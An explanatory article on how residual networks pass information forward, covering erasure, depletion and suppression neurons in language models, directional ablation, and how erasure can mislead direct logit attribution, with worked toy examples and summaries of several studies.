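# Erasure neurons and directional ablation in residual networks

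## How a residual network stores and passes on information

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer reads a shared vector, computes a change, and adds that change to the vector instead of replacing it. Image classifiers adopted this design in 2015, and the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, has used it since 2017. A layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Some neurons appear to do this, and researchers call them erasure neurons. Researchers also remove information themselves using directional ablation, in which they subtract the vector's component along a chosen direction and observe how the network behaves without it.

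### The running sum

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the residual connection in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to fix a problem with training deep networks. They had trained ordinary image classifiers of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The 34-layer network's top guess was wrong for 28.54% of the validation images, against 27.94% for the 18-layer network. Overfitting could not explain the difference, because the deeper network also had a higher error on its own training data. In principle, a 34-layer network can always match an 18-layer one if 18 of its layers copy the smaller network and the other 16 pass on their input unchanged, but training was not finding that solution or any other as good.

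The remedy was to make handing-on the default. If a few layers ought to compute some function H(x), let them compute only the difference F(x) = H(x) − x, and add the input back afterwards:

output = x + F(x)

Because the network adds the input x to the layers' output, layers whose weights are all zero pass x through unchanged. This addition requires no extra parameters. With it, the 18-layer network's error was almost unchanged at 27.88%, while the 34-layer network's fell to 25.03%.

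*Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), put the same connection around every layer of a language model. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and then alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and copy information from one token position to another. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons and treats each position separately. All of these layers produce vectors of the same width, so the network can simply add them up. The contents of F have changed a good deal since 2015, but, as Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, point out, the residual connection itself has kept its original form. Applied layer after layer, it gives

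x_final = x₀ + Σₗ (aₗ + mₗ)

where x₀ is the embedding and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP layer in block l.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. There is one stream at each token position. It does no processing of its own and serves as the channel through which layers communicate: each layer reads from it and writes to it. The sum also splits further than the formula shows, since an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs and an MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs. Anything that adds its own vector to the stream, whether a head, a whole MLP layer or one neuron, counts as a component. What a component has written stays in the stream until another component cancels it. (This is cleaner in transformers than in the original image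 networks, where He and colleagues applied a function after each addition that set negative numbers to zero, so that information could vanish without anyone writing its opposite.)

Some of the newest models depart from the single plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with four parallel streams per token, which it mixes between layers without changing their average. Its designers also kept the coefficients for reading and writing non-negative to avoid signals cancelling each other, though a layer's own output can still point against what the streams hold. Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) announced in July, retrieves earlier representations selectively. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes a version of this scheme in which each block reads a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier updates, with weights that depend on the content. A later layer could drop an old update by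 giving it almost no weight instead of cancelling it, though trained models may not do this. In March, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) found in *Ablate and Rescue* that the internal mechanisms of the multi-stream design had not been explored, so most of what researchers know about erasure concerns models with one stream.

### Directions, and neurons that read and write them

The stream is a list of numbers, but the individual numbers have no special status. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for information in directions, which are vectors of length 1 in the stream's space.

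A toy stream with two dimensions holds x = (7, 1), and v = (0.6, 0.8) is a direction in it. The stream's component along v is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results: x·v = 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. The projection of x onto v is this component times v, or 5v = (3, 4). Subtracting the projection from x leaves (4, −3), which is orthogonal to v because their dot product is zero. Directional ablation is this subtraction. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. For x and v, it is 5 / 7.07, or about 0.71. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

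A neuron in an MLP layer has a simple description in these terms. Leaving out constant offsets,

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(rᵢ·x) wᵢ

Neuron i has a read vector rᵢ and a write vector wᵢ. It takes the dot product of the stream with rᵢ and applies a function f, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies wᵢ by this activation and adds the product to the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed interpreting the read vectors as the keys of a memory and the write vectors as the values stored under them. The inner layer typically has four neurons per dimension of the stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

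Suppose a neuron's read vector is the v from the example, so its activation is 5. Its effect on the stream depends on its write vector. If the write vector is also v, the neuron adds (3, 4) and the stream's component along v doubles to 10. If it is (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to v, the component stays at 5 and the neuron adds new information to the stream. If it is −v, the neuron adds (−3, −4) and the component drops to zero. A neuron that writes more of what it reads is a preserve neuron, and one that removes what it reads is an erasure neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sort neurons by the same cosine between reading and writing weights and use the terms enrichment and depletion.

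A neuron that writes −v matches directional ablation exactly only in the toy case. Real write vectors vary in length, and a neuron that writes −0.3v would reduce the original component of 5 to 3.5. And with ReLU, the neuron does nothing when the stream's component along v is negative, whereas ablation removes the component whatever its sign.

Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, which have two read vectors. A gated neuron's activation is the residual stream's dot product with one read vector, multiplied by a ReLU-like function of the stream's dot product with the other. The activation can be negative, so the neuron can add its write vector in one context and subtract it in another.

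### Normalisation and the step to a prediction

Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it, which keeps the numbers in a range that makes training easier. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Layer normalisation, an older version, first subtracts the average of the entries from each entry.

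The position of layer normalisation affects the running sum. The original transformer normalised after each addition, which rescales the stream itself every time. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls this order post-layer normalisation. In the models Elhage and colleagues studied, each layer normalises only what it reads and leaves the stream as a plain sum. They showed that layer normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, except for the division, because the divisor depends on everything in the stream at that moment.

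Because of that division, ablating one direction also rescales what later layers receive from the rest of the stream. The toy stream (7, 1) has a root mean square of 5, so a later layer receives the part orthogonal to v, (4, −3), as (0.8, −0.6). Ablating v lowers the root mean square to about 3.54, and the later layer then receives the same part as (1.13, −0.85), which is about 41% larger. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, one direction is usually a much smaller share of the whole, so the effect is smaller, but it is not zero.

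After the last block, the network normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the stream with a token's vector is that token's logit, its score as the next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum if the divisor in the final normalisation is held fixed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used this sum to measure each layer's direct effect, which is its contribution to a logit without passing through any later layer.

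*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note on a transformer with a single block, gives an example of such a sum. The model must finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last token is "E" after "IN". The highest-scoring token is "Mrs" on the path straight from the embedding, "ely" in the attention layer and "ATION" in the MLP layer. But "E" is the only continuation that scores fairly highly in all three, and the model predicts it when the scores are added. A component's highest-scoring token can therefore be a poor guide to what the network does with that component's output.

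### Superposition and the shortage of space

In the same small model, the largest weight from "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The note attributes such weights to compression, since 4,096 tokens and everything computed about them must pass through a stream of 256 dimensions.

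The standard account of this idea is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with d, as *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and two random directions in 7,168 dimensions have a cosine of only about 0.01 in magnitude. The overlap causes interference, because a neuron that reads one feature also picks up a little of every other feature that overlaps with it. Interference is low when few features are active at once.

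Sources disagree about how firmly superposition is established in large models. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the interpretable directions that sparse autoencoders recover from language models as direct evidence for it. These autoencoders are auxiliary networks that split activations into many candidate features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis. The more cautious view seems right, because an autoencoder returns as many directions as its designers give it room for, so a long list of them is weaker evidence than it might appear. Not all overlap between features is noise, since *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* found that related features lie at meaningful angles to one another. Whether or not the overlap is meaningful, removing one direction weakens the features that overlap with it. A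 feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the ablated one loses 1% of its strength along its own direction, and at a cosine of 0.5 it loses a quarter.

Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that, with four neurons per dimension in every MLP layer, the stream halfway through a 50-block transformer has 100 times as many neurons before it as it has dimensions, and as many again after it, all communicating through the same vector. The stream is no roomier in current models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two DeepSeek-V4 models, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Each layer holds 385 small MLPs of 3,072 neurons, which gives about 10,000 neurons per dimension across all layers. Only seven of these small MLPs run in each layer for each token, but that still puts about 90 active neurons per dimension before the midpoint, or over 20 if the model's four streams are counted as extra room.

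If space is this scarce, a component that clears out old contributions would be useful. Elhage and colleagues guessed that some components do this, and called the role "memory management". As evidence, they briefly described some neurons whose read and write vectors had a very negative cosine similarity, and some attention heads that attended mainly to their own token and appeared to write back the negative of what they read there. They added that such components might delete information only under certain conditions, as part of a particular computation rather than as general cleanup.

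The argument gives a reason why a network might clear space, but the reason is weaker than the ratios suggest. A neuron that is inactive on a given token takes up no space in the stream, and the active ones need not each write a separate feature. Elhage and colleagues themselves found that the embeddings and the unembedding mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other layers. A neuron can also write the opposite of what it reads for reasons unrelated to space, such as to weaken a prediction that earlier layers have made too strong.

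### Two meanings of erasure

"Erasure" can mean that a researcher removes information from a network or that the network's own layers remove it, and one experiment can involve both. McGrath and colleagues switched off attention layers by replacing their output with output from other prompts. They suspected from the response of later MLP layers that these layers had been erasing what the attention layers wrote.

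An erasure neuron develops during training and, on ordinary inputs and without any intervention, removes a signal that an earlier component wrote to the stream. Researchers also erase neurons or directions, to make a concept or behaviour disappear and so learn what it depended on. These two kinds of erasure can have opposite effects, because removing an erasure neuron leaves more of the signal that the neuron would have erased in the stream.

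Erasure neurons and directional ablation also interfere with each other. For example, a neuron that reads the component along v and writes back −0.3 times that component reduces a component of 5 to 3.5. If a researcher ablates v before the neuron reads the stream, the neuron writes nothing. The ablation removes 5, but the stream after the neuron differs from its normal state by only 3.5.

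## Neurons that write the opposite of what they read

An erasure neuron's read and write vectors have a cosine similarity close to −1. Calculating this similarity requires only the network's weights, so a researcher can check every neuron in a model without running the model on any text. Gerstner and Schütze's calculation took less than a minute per model.

A neuron that reads the direction r and writes −0.8r reduces a component of 5 along r to 1. It leaves a component of −5 almost unchanged, because GELU, the smoothed version of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, is almost zero at −5.

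This neuron erases only one side of the direction. It could erase both if a constant offset, added before the activation function, kept it switched on. With an offset of 10, components of 5 and −5 produce activations of 15 and 5, and the neuron leaves components of −7 and −9. The gap between them has shrunk from 10 to 2, and the constant shift of −8 carries no information about the input. This may help to explain a pattern that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) lists among its unsolved mysteries. In GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of open models, almost all the neurons that are active on a very large share of tokens have read and write vectors that point in nearly opposite directions.

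Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosines in these models stop at roughly −0.8 and 0.8, so none reaches the ideal of exactly −1. A neuron at the lower limit might write −0.8r + 0.6s, where s is a direction orthogonal to r. It turns a component of 5 along r into 1 along r and 3 along s. Most of the signal along r is gone, but a copy three-fifths as large now lies along s, where a later layer could read it. Such a neuron may be moving information instead of deleting it, and we can't tell which from its weights alone.

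### Kearney's erase and preserve neurons

Kearney (2023) named these neurons in an MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, but had set out to study which neurons pass information to which others. A neuron can only pass information to neurons that read the stream after it has written, so Kearney expected each write vector to align best with read vectors in the next few layers. To check, Kearney compared every write vector with every read vector in GPT-2 Medium and in GPT-J, a larger open model.

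In most layers, the write vectors aligned best with read vectors in their own layer, which are applied before the layer writes its output. In many of the aligned pairs, both vectors belonged to the same neuron. These neurons were the preserve neurons and the erasure neurons, which Kearney called erase neurons.

Kearney then picked a few neurons of each kind from layer 1 of GPT-2, which seemed to have the highest share of them, and ran the model on the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English texts. For each erase neuron, Kearney recorded the stream's component along the read vector before the MLP layer, and again after adding that one neuron's output. The values tended to move closer to zero, their standard deviation fell, and they correlated much less with the original values. The drop in correlation is the stronger result, because a neuron that scaled every value down by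 80% would also narrow the spread but would leave the correlation at 1.

Kearney also measured the output of the whole MLP layer along the same direction. With the erase neuron, this output correlated only somewhat with the layer's input, and the correlation rose substantially when Kearney removed the neuron. Preserve neurons had the opposite effects. They widened the spread, often into two peaks that might correspond to a feature being present or absent. The layer's output along their read vector correlated closely with its input, and this correlation vanished or changed sign without them.

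Kearney concluded that a single erase neuron accounted for much of the removal of old information from its direction. The whole-layer result also fits a more modest explanation, that the erase neuron may mostly offset what other neurons in its layer write. To remove a signal, a layer must add its negative, so its output along r should correlate strongly and negatively with its input. A weak correlation suggests that the layer as a whole leaves the direction roughly as it was. The rise in correlation suggests that the other neurons write more of r whenever r is present, which the erase neuron would then offset. The narrower spread does not rule this out, because Kearney measured it with the erase neuron's output alone.

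Kearney's explanation of why residual networks need erase neurons is close to Elhage and colleagues' memory-management idea. Preserve neurons would complement erase neurons by strengthening important features against interference from overlapping ones. Kearney suggested that both kinds might exist in residual networks other than language models.

The thesis did not test this account. Kearney examined a handful of neurons in one layer, plotted the changes without giving numbers in the text, and did not check whether removing a neuron altered the model's predictions. The alignment between read and write vectors is well supported for two models, but the idea that it serves to free up space is still a hypothesis.

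### Six classes of gated neuron

Gated neurons complicate the definition because they have two read vectors. Gerstner and Schütze call them the gate vector and the linear input vector, and write the activation as

Swish(gate·x) × (input·x)

where x is the normalised stream and Swish is another smoothed version of ReLU. When the gate term is positive, the neuron writes in proportion to the stream's component along the linear input vector, whatever that component's sign. A gated neuron can therefore shrink both sides of a direction without an offset.

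Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by the cosine between the write vector and the linear input vector, and by the absolute value of the cosine between the write vector and the gate vector. They ignore the sign of the second cosine because reversing both the linear input vector and the write vector flips that sign without changing the neuron's behaviour. They treat a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 as alignment, and anything closer to zero as no relation. The table gives the six resulting classes and their shares of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data.

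| Class | Write vector and linear input vector | Write vector and gate vector | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | opposed | aligned | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | opposed | unrelated | 3.5% |
| Enrichment | same direction | aligned | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | unrelated | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | 54.6% |

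For example, a conditional depletion neuron might have a linear input vector that represents "the next word is *review*" and a gate vector that represents "the next word is a verb". This neuron would weaken the prediction *review* only when the stream also indicates a verb. A proportional change neuron with these two vectors swapped would detect *review* with its gate, then strengthen that prediction if a verb seemed likely and weaken it otherwise.

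Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is generous. A write vector with a cosine of −0.5 to the read direction has only a quarter of its squared length along that direction, so most of what it writes is in other directions. Even with this threshold, the two depletion classes together make up under 4% of OLMo-7B's neurons.

Across 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, the median cosine between linear input and write vectors was positive in early layers and negative in the last layers. Conditional enrichment neurons dominated the early-middle layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, up to half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 wrote along a direction they read, and more than 80% of all such neurons in the model were conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons appeared mostly in the last few layers, and some models, including OLMo, also had many conditional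 depletion neurons in somewhat earlier layers.

Gerstner and Schütze proposed that enrichment neurons add related concepts early on, such as *Dublin* when the stream contains *Ireland*, and that depletion neurons later remove attributes the model does not need for its next prediction. They left the ablation experiments that could test this to future work. In September 2026, Gerstner and three co-authors followed up with *Weakening neurons*, which sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones.

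### Opposed pairs as a product of training

A layer has thousands of read and write vectors, so some of them might align without any neuron having learned it. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, tested whether the pairing within each neuron is learned. They trained ungated language models of 29, 124 and 405 million parameters, with three random starting points for each size. They then kept each model's vectors fixed and shuffled which write vector belonged to which read vector, 999 times. They compared the symmetry of the layers' updates, which measures how closely neurons write along the directions they read. In every trained model, the actual pairing made the updates more symmetric than any of the shuffled pairings did. Before training, the symmetry of the actual pairing was not unusual compared with the shuffled ones.

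In the 405-million-parameter models, 83% of neurons wrote against the direction they responded to, up from half before training. The share was 98.5% among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each block. These figures are much higher than the 4% for OLMo-7B, partly because Oh and colleagues counted any angle above 90 degrees, while Gerstner and Schütze required at least 120. So most of the 83% are not erasure neurons in the strict sense.

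Oh and colleagues shuffled the write vectors among neurons partway through training, then resumed it. Each neuron's write vector moved back towards the one it had before the shuffle, while the read vectors barely moved. For three of the four points in training they tested, the model's error returned to normal even though the write vectors stopped about halfway back, at a cosine near 0.5. Training therefore favours opposed pairs, but the model can perform equally well with different pairings. Strongly opposed pairs did not form when the researchers trained on the same words in random order, so they depend on the text having something to predict beyond word frequencies.

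None of this explains what the opposed pairs are for, and Oh and colleagues leave the question open. About seven neurons in ten wrote against their own read direction, barely affected the next-token scores, and produced output that neurons in later blocks read. This is at least as consistent with moving information as with deleting it, which is a reason not to describe opposed neurons simply as deleting information.

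The position of these neurons also varies by architecture. In the ungated models that Oh and colleagues trained, opposition was strongest near the middle. Neurons that amplify what they read appeared in the last blocks, where gated models tend towards depletion. Gurnee and colleagues found their frequently active, opposed neurons mostly in the first quarter of the network. An explanation that requires late erasure, such as a final clean-up before the prediction, could hold for only some models.

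### Suppression neurons, entropy neurons and copy suppression

Erasure neurons are easy to confuse with several other kinds of component that counteract something in the residual stream. Suppression neurons, for example, lower the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as those that contain an opening parenthesis. Gurnee and colleagues identified them by multiplying each neuron's write vector by the unembedding matrix, which shows which tokens the neuron promotes or demotes. This definition doesn't depend on the read vector, so a neuron that detects the end of a sentence and lowers the score of "(" is a suppression neuron even though it doesn't erase what it reads.

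In GPT-2 and Pythia, neurons that promote a set of tokens become more common from the middle of the network onwards, and suppression neurons become much more common at the very end. Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues infer that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and that many neurons, some promoting the tokens and others suppressing them, give the model a better-calibrated estimate than one neuron could.

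In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found 1,729 neurons that strongly promote or suppress a small set of tokens. By my count from their figures, 275 of these (16%) also belong to one of the depletion classes, compared with under 4% of all neurons.

Only one of the 410 neurons that the researchers labelled as suppression neurons writes the opposite of what it reads, but they warn that their rule for telling promotion from suppression in gated neurons is not very reliable.

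Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, described a type of neuron that comes closer to erasure. In OPT, a family of models with ReLU neurons, some early neurons respond to particular tokens. Their output promotes likely next tokens and also removes information about the token that triggered them. Voita and colleagues called this the first known example of a mechanism for removing information from the stream. Kearney had made the same claim about erase neurons, and Elhage and colleagues had briefly described candidates in 2021. Voita and colleagues did not compare read and write vectors, so it is unclear whether their neurons meet the definition by cosine.

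Entropy neurons adjust how confident a prediction is. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that these neurons have unusually large weights but write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix barely reads. They act through the final normalisation, where a large addition to the stream raises the divisor and shrinks every logit. If two candidate tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. Doubling the divisor halves the logits to 2 and 1, which lowers that probability to 73% without changing the ranking.

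Attention heads perform copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues described one such head in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's score. Like an erasure neuron, it opposes something that earlier layers wrote, but only if the token occurs earlier in the context. An MLP neuron cannot detect that earlier occurrence by itself because it reads only one position.

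### Hard cases for the definition

A neuron can have perfectly opposed read and write vectors and almost never fire. If it has a large negative offset, it stays inactive unless the stream's component along r is exceptionally high. Its cosine would mark it as an erasure neuron, although it erases almost nothing on ordinary text. Such neurons seem to be the exception. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) report in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, that in OLMo-7B, the more strongly a neuron's linear input and write vectors oppose each other, the more often its gate is positive. Still, any claim about how much a neuron erases needs its firing rate as well as its cosine.

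Other neurons overshoot. A neuron that writes −1.6r turns a component of 5 into −3, which is smaller in magnitude but has the opposite sign. A later neuron that reads −r could recover the full signal. If a neuron writes a larger multiple than −2r, the remainder is larger in magnitude than the original. Two neurons in the same layer can also overshoot together. If each writes −0.8r, both read the same 5 and together they leave −3.

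Normalisation adds to the problem because a neuron reads the normalised stream but writes to the unnormalised one. For example, if the component is 5 and normalisation divides it by 2, the neuron that writes −0.8r reads 2.5, writes −2 and leaves 3 in the stream. If normalisation divides it by 0.5, the neuron reads 10, writes −8 and leaves −3. The same neuron can therefore erase too little in one context and reverse the signal in another, even though the cosine is −1 in both. "Erasure" is a fair description only where the remainder is close to zero.

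The hardest cases are neurons that write the opposite of what they read for a purpose other than erasure. Gerstner and Schütze found only two entropy neurons in OLMo-7B, and both are conditional depletion neurons. If they work like other entropy neurons, their opposite write changes the length of the residual stream and thereby the model's confidence. The direction they shrink need not hold any information to be erased.

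Neuron 10900 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B is another conditional depletion neuron. Both of its read vectors respond when the stream does not already predict *these* but does contain predictions such as *today* or *nowadays*. The neuron then promotes *these*, which would make sense if *days* came next. Geometrically, it reads "minus *these*" and writes the opposite, but in practice it adds a missing prediction. Removing a negative amount of something is the same operation as adding a positive amount, so the cosine does not show which description suits the computation.

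### How much the weights can show

These cases support the general objection that weights show what a neuron could do, but not what it does on real text. The clearest example is neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose linear input and write vectors have a cosine of −0.85. Its write vector corresponds to the token *again*, and both read vectors correspond to "minus *again*". Because the read vectors are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected both dot products to have the same sign on most tokens, which would make the activation positive. When they ran the model on 20 million tokens of its training data, the gate product was positive and the linear product negative 67.7% of the time, so the activation was usually negative.

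On a further 17.3% of tokens, both products were negative and the neuron reinforced the prediction of *again* instead of erasing it, even though its weights place it firmly in the depletion class. Suppose the stream moderately favours *again*, giving a gate product of −1 and a linear product of −2. Swish turns −1 into about −0.27, whereas ReLU would turn it into zero. The activation is then −0.27 × −2 = 0.54, so the neuron adds more of *again*. The strongest activations of this type often came where *again* was the correct next token, for instance after *once*.

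Individual cosines can also miss erasure that several neurons perform together. Oh and colleagues measured symmetry in the middle layers of models they trained, and found that only a third of it came from neurons writing along their own read directions. The rest came from pairs of neurons in which each reads what the other writes. A neuron whose own vectors are unrelated could therefore help cancel a signal. The opposite error is also possible, since *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows that some large weights play no useful role in the model's behaviour.

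The weights are still informative despite this objection. In the two larger sizes of ungated model that Oh and colleagues trained, the sign of the relation between a neuron's raw read and write vectors matched the sign they measured on real inputs for 96–99% of neurons. The match was poorer in the input blocks of OLMo-1B, where the weights suggested amplification but the actual updates did not.

Two other studies from 2026 used interventions to test predictions made from weights, though neither focused on erasure neurons specifically. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranked GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their weights connect them to five induction heads, which help the model continue repeated sequences. Replacing the outputs of the top 1,000 neurons with their averages removed 19.5% of the model's gain from repetition, compared with 0.1% for random sets of the same size.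 Replacing the top 100 removed less than 1%. The weights identified neurons that matter as a group, but a high rank was weak evidence that any one neuron was important.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compared the alignment between a component's write vector and later read vectors with the strength of the response measured downstream. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in every model. However, the alignment score has no sign, so it predicts how strongly a later direction responds but can't distinguish erasure, where the response cancels the signal, from reinforcement.

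A strongly negative cosine is therefore a good way to find candidates, and in ungated models it usually indicates the direction of a neuron's effect correctly. But it does not establish that the neuron removed a signal written by an earlier component. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* sets a stricter standard for what it calls clean-up behaviour: a component writes a direction, later components use it, another component cancels it, and the rest of the network then uses the direction for something else or reads it out as part of the prediction. Checking for that sequence requires running the model.

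## Tracking what is written and later removed

Researchers can record what each component adds to the residual stream as a model processes real text, then check how much remains in later layers. Many analyses omit this check. Direct logit attribution, a common way to measure a component's contribution to a prediction, assumes that whatever the component writes stays in the stream until the end.

### Direct logit attribution

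The method multiplies the embedding and each component's output by the unembedding separately, to see what each adds to the logit of a token t:

logit(t) = Σ (c·u) / ρ

Here c is the vector a component wrote, u is the unembedding vector of t (with the learned constants of the final normalisation folded in), and ρ is the divisor in that normalisation. Each term is one component's direct effect on t. Researchers often compare two tokens, such as the model's top two predictions, by replacing u with the difference between their unembedding vectors. This cancels out anything that raises all logits equally.

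Researchers take the divisor's value from the actual run and treat it as a constant, as in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026). The total is still almost exactly right. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the embedding and layer contributions add up to within 0.04 of the true logit difference of 4.31. However, the individual terms leave out any effect a component has through the divisor. An entropy neuron, for instance, can shrink every logit and still have a direct effect close to zero.

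The terms also largely cancel each other. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits the logits of 18 models into contributions from individual neurons and small parts of attention heads. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. With a net total of 10 logits, that would be 80 in favour and 70 against. In Oskin's main model, a 12-layer transformer, 53 components are enough to reach 90% of the net total, but reaching 90% of the total with signs ignored takes 23,971, about half of all components. This cancellation is not necessarily erasure, because two components can push in opposite directions without either reading the other's output.

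When one component reads and cancels another's output, attribution can overstate the first one's effect. Suppose an early head adds 4 along the unembedding vector of some token, a later head reads this and adds −3.6, and a neuron adds 2. If the unembedding vector has length 1 and the divisor is 2, the direct effects are 2, −1.8 and 1, and the logit is 1.2. Attribution ranks the early head highest. But without it, the later head would have nothing to cancel, so the logit would fall only to 1, which makes the early head's total effect 0.2.

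The arithmetic is correct, but a direct effect by definition leaves out how later components respond, so it doesn't measure how much the component matters to the prediction.

### Three steps and a ratio

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, by Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), defines erasure as the first three steps of the clean-up sequence: a component writes its output, later components use that output, and another component reads it and writes its negative. This definition does not require the network to reuse the cleared direction, and it applies to attention heads and whole layers as well as neurons.

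To measure how much of an output is left, Janiak and colleagues use the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a·b / |b|²

The vector b is what the component wrote, and a is the stream at some later point. The ratio a·b/|b|² measures how much of b is present in a. If b = (3, 4) and a = (7, 1), the dot product and |b|² are both 25, so the ratio is 1 and the output is fully present. If a = (4, −3), the ratio is 0. The vector a can also be another component's output. A head that writes −0.9b has a ratio of −0.9, which means it removes 90% of b. Cosine similarity is −1 both for this head and for one that writes −0.1b, so it doesn't measure how much either removes.

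The ratio can also be misleading. Other components may write along b, which would keep the ratio high even if the original output were gone. The ratio would also drop if a component wrote −b on every input without reading b, but the third step requires the component to respond to what it removes. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention.

### A head whose output disappears

Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a small language model that Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. It has four layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They ran it on 300 samples of its training data and tracked each component's output through the later layers.

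The most interesting case was L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, both counted from zero). The projection ratio for its output rose from about 0 to about 1 when the head wrote to the residual stream, and stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2 wrote to the stream.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote against L0H2's output, together removing a median of 90.7% of it. In the middle half of cases, the share ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads sometimes overshot and left a small amount of the opposite vector.

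To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues cut the path between them. An attention head computes where to attend separately from what to copy. They subtracted L0H2's output only from the input that determines what the heads copy, and left it in the stream for everything else. With the path cut, 0.91 of L0H2's output remained after the attention heads in layer 2, instead of 0.12, and the typical erasing head no longer wrote against it. The ratio still fell somewhat after that, which suggests that later components also help remove the output.

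This is strong evidence for the first and third steps of the definition in this model. There is no comparable evidence for the second, because Janiak and colleagues did not identify any component that uses L0H2's output before it is removed. Nor did they show that other components later use the cleared direction. The experiment therefore shows that the model removes a signal, but not that it does so to free up space, as Elhage and colleagues had speculated.

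### How erasure misleads attribution

Janiak and colleagues next compared the direct effects of L0H2 with those of the six heads that erase its output. They measured effects on the difference between the model's top two logits at every position in 30 samples of training text. The erasing heads also have other functions, so the researchers counted only the part of their output that came from reading L0H2. They isolated this part by running the heads with and without L0H2's output and subtracting one result from the other.

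The two sets of direct effects had a correlation of −0.702, and the line of best fit had a slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the direct effect attributed to L0H2. This is less than the 90.7% above. The two figures can differ because the 90.7% covers only what the heads write along L0H2's output, while the logits also depend on what they write in other directions.

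The researchers then looked for prompts on which attribution would overstate L0H2's contribution. They chose four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with the head's output and, for each token, wrote a prompt that it would naturally continue.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
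| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| The start of a Python class, ending in "def" | __ | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

L0H2 has a positive attribution to the model's top prediction on all four prompts. Someone who analysed only the cupboard prompt might conclude that the head helps the model produce "bottom" as the opposite of "top".

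To check this, Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts. A head that used the words of the prompt should then stop favouring "bottom", but L0H2's direct effect barely changed. When they did the same to the heads with the highest direct effects on each prompt, those effects changed sharply. They concluded that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these four predictions.

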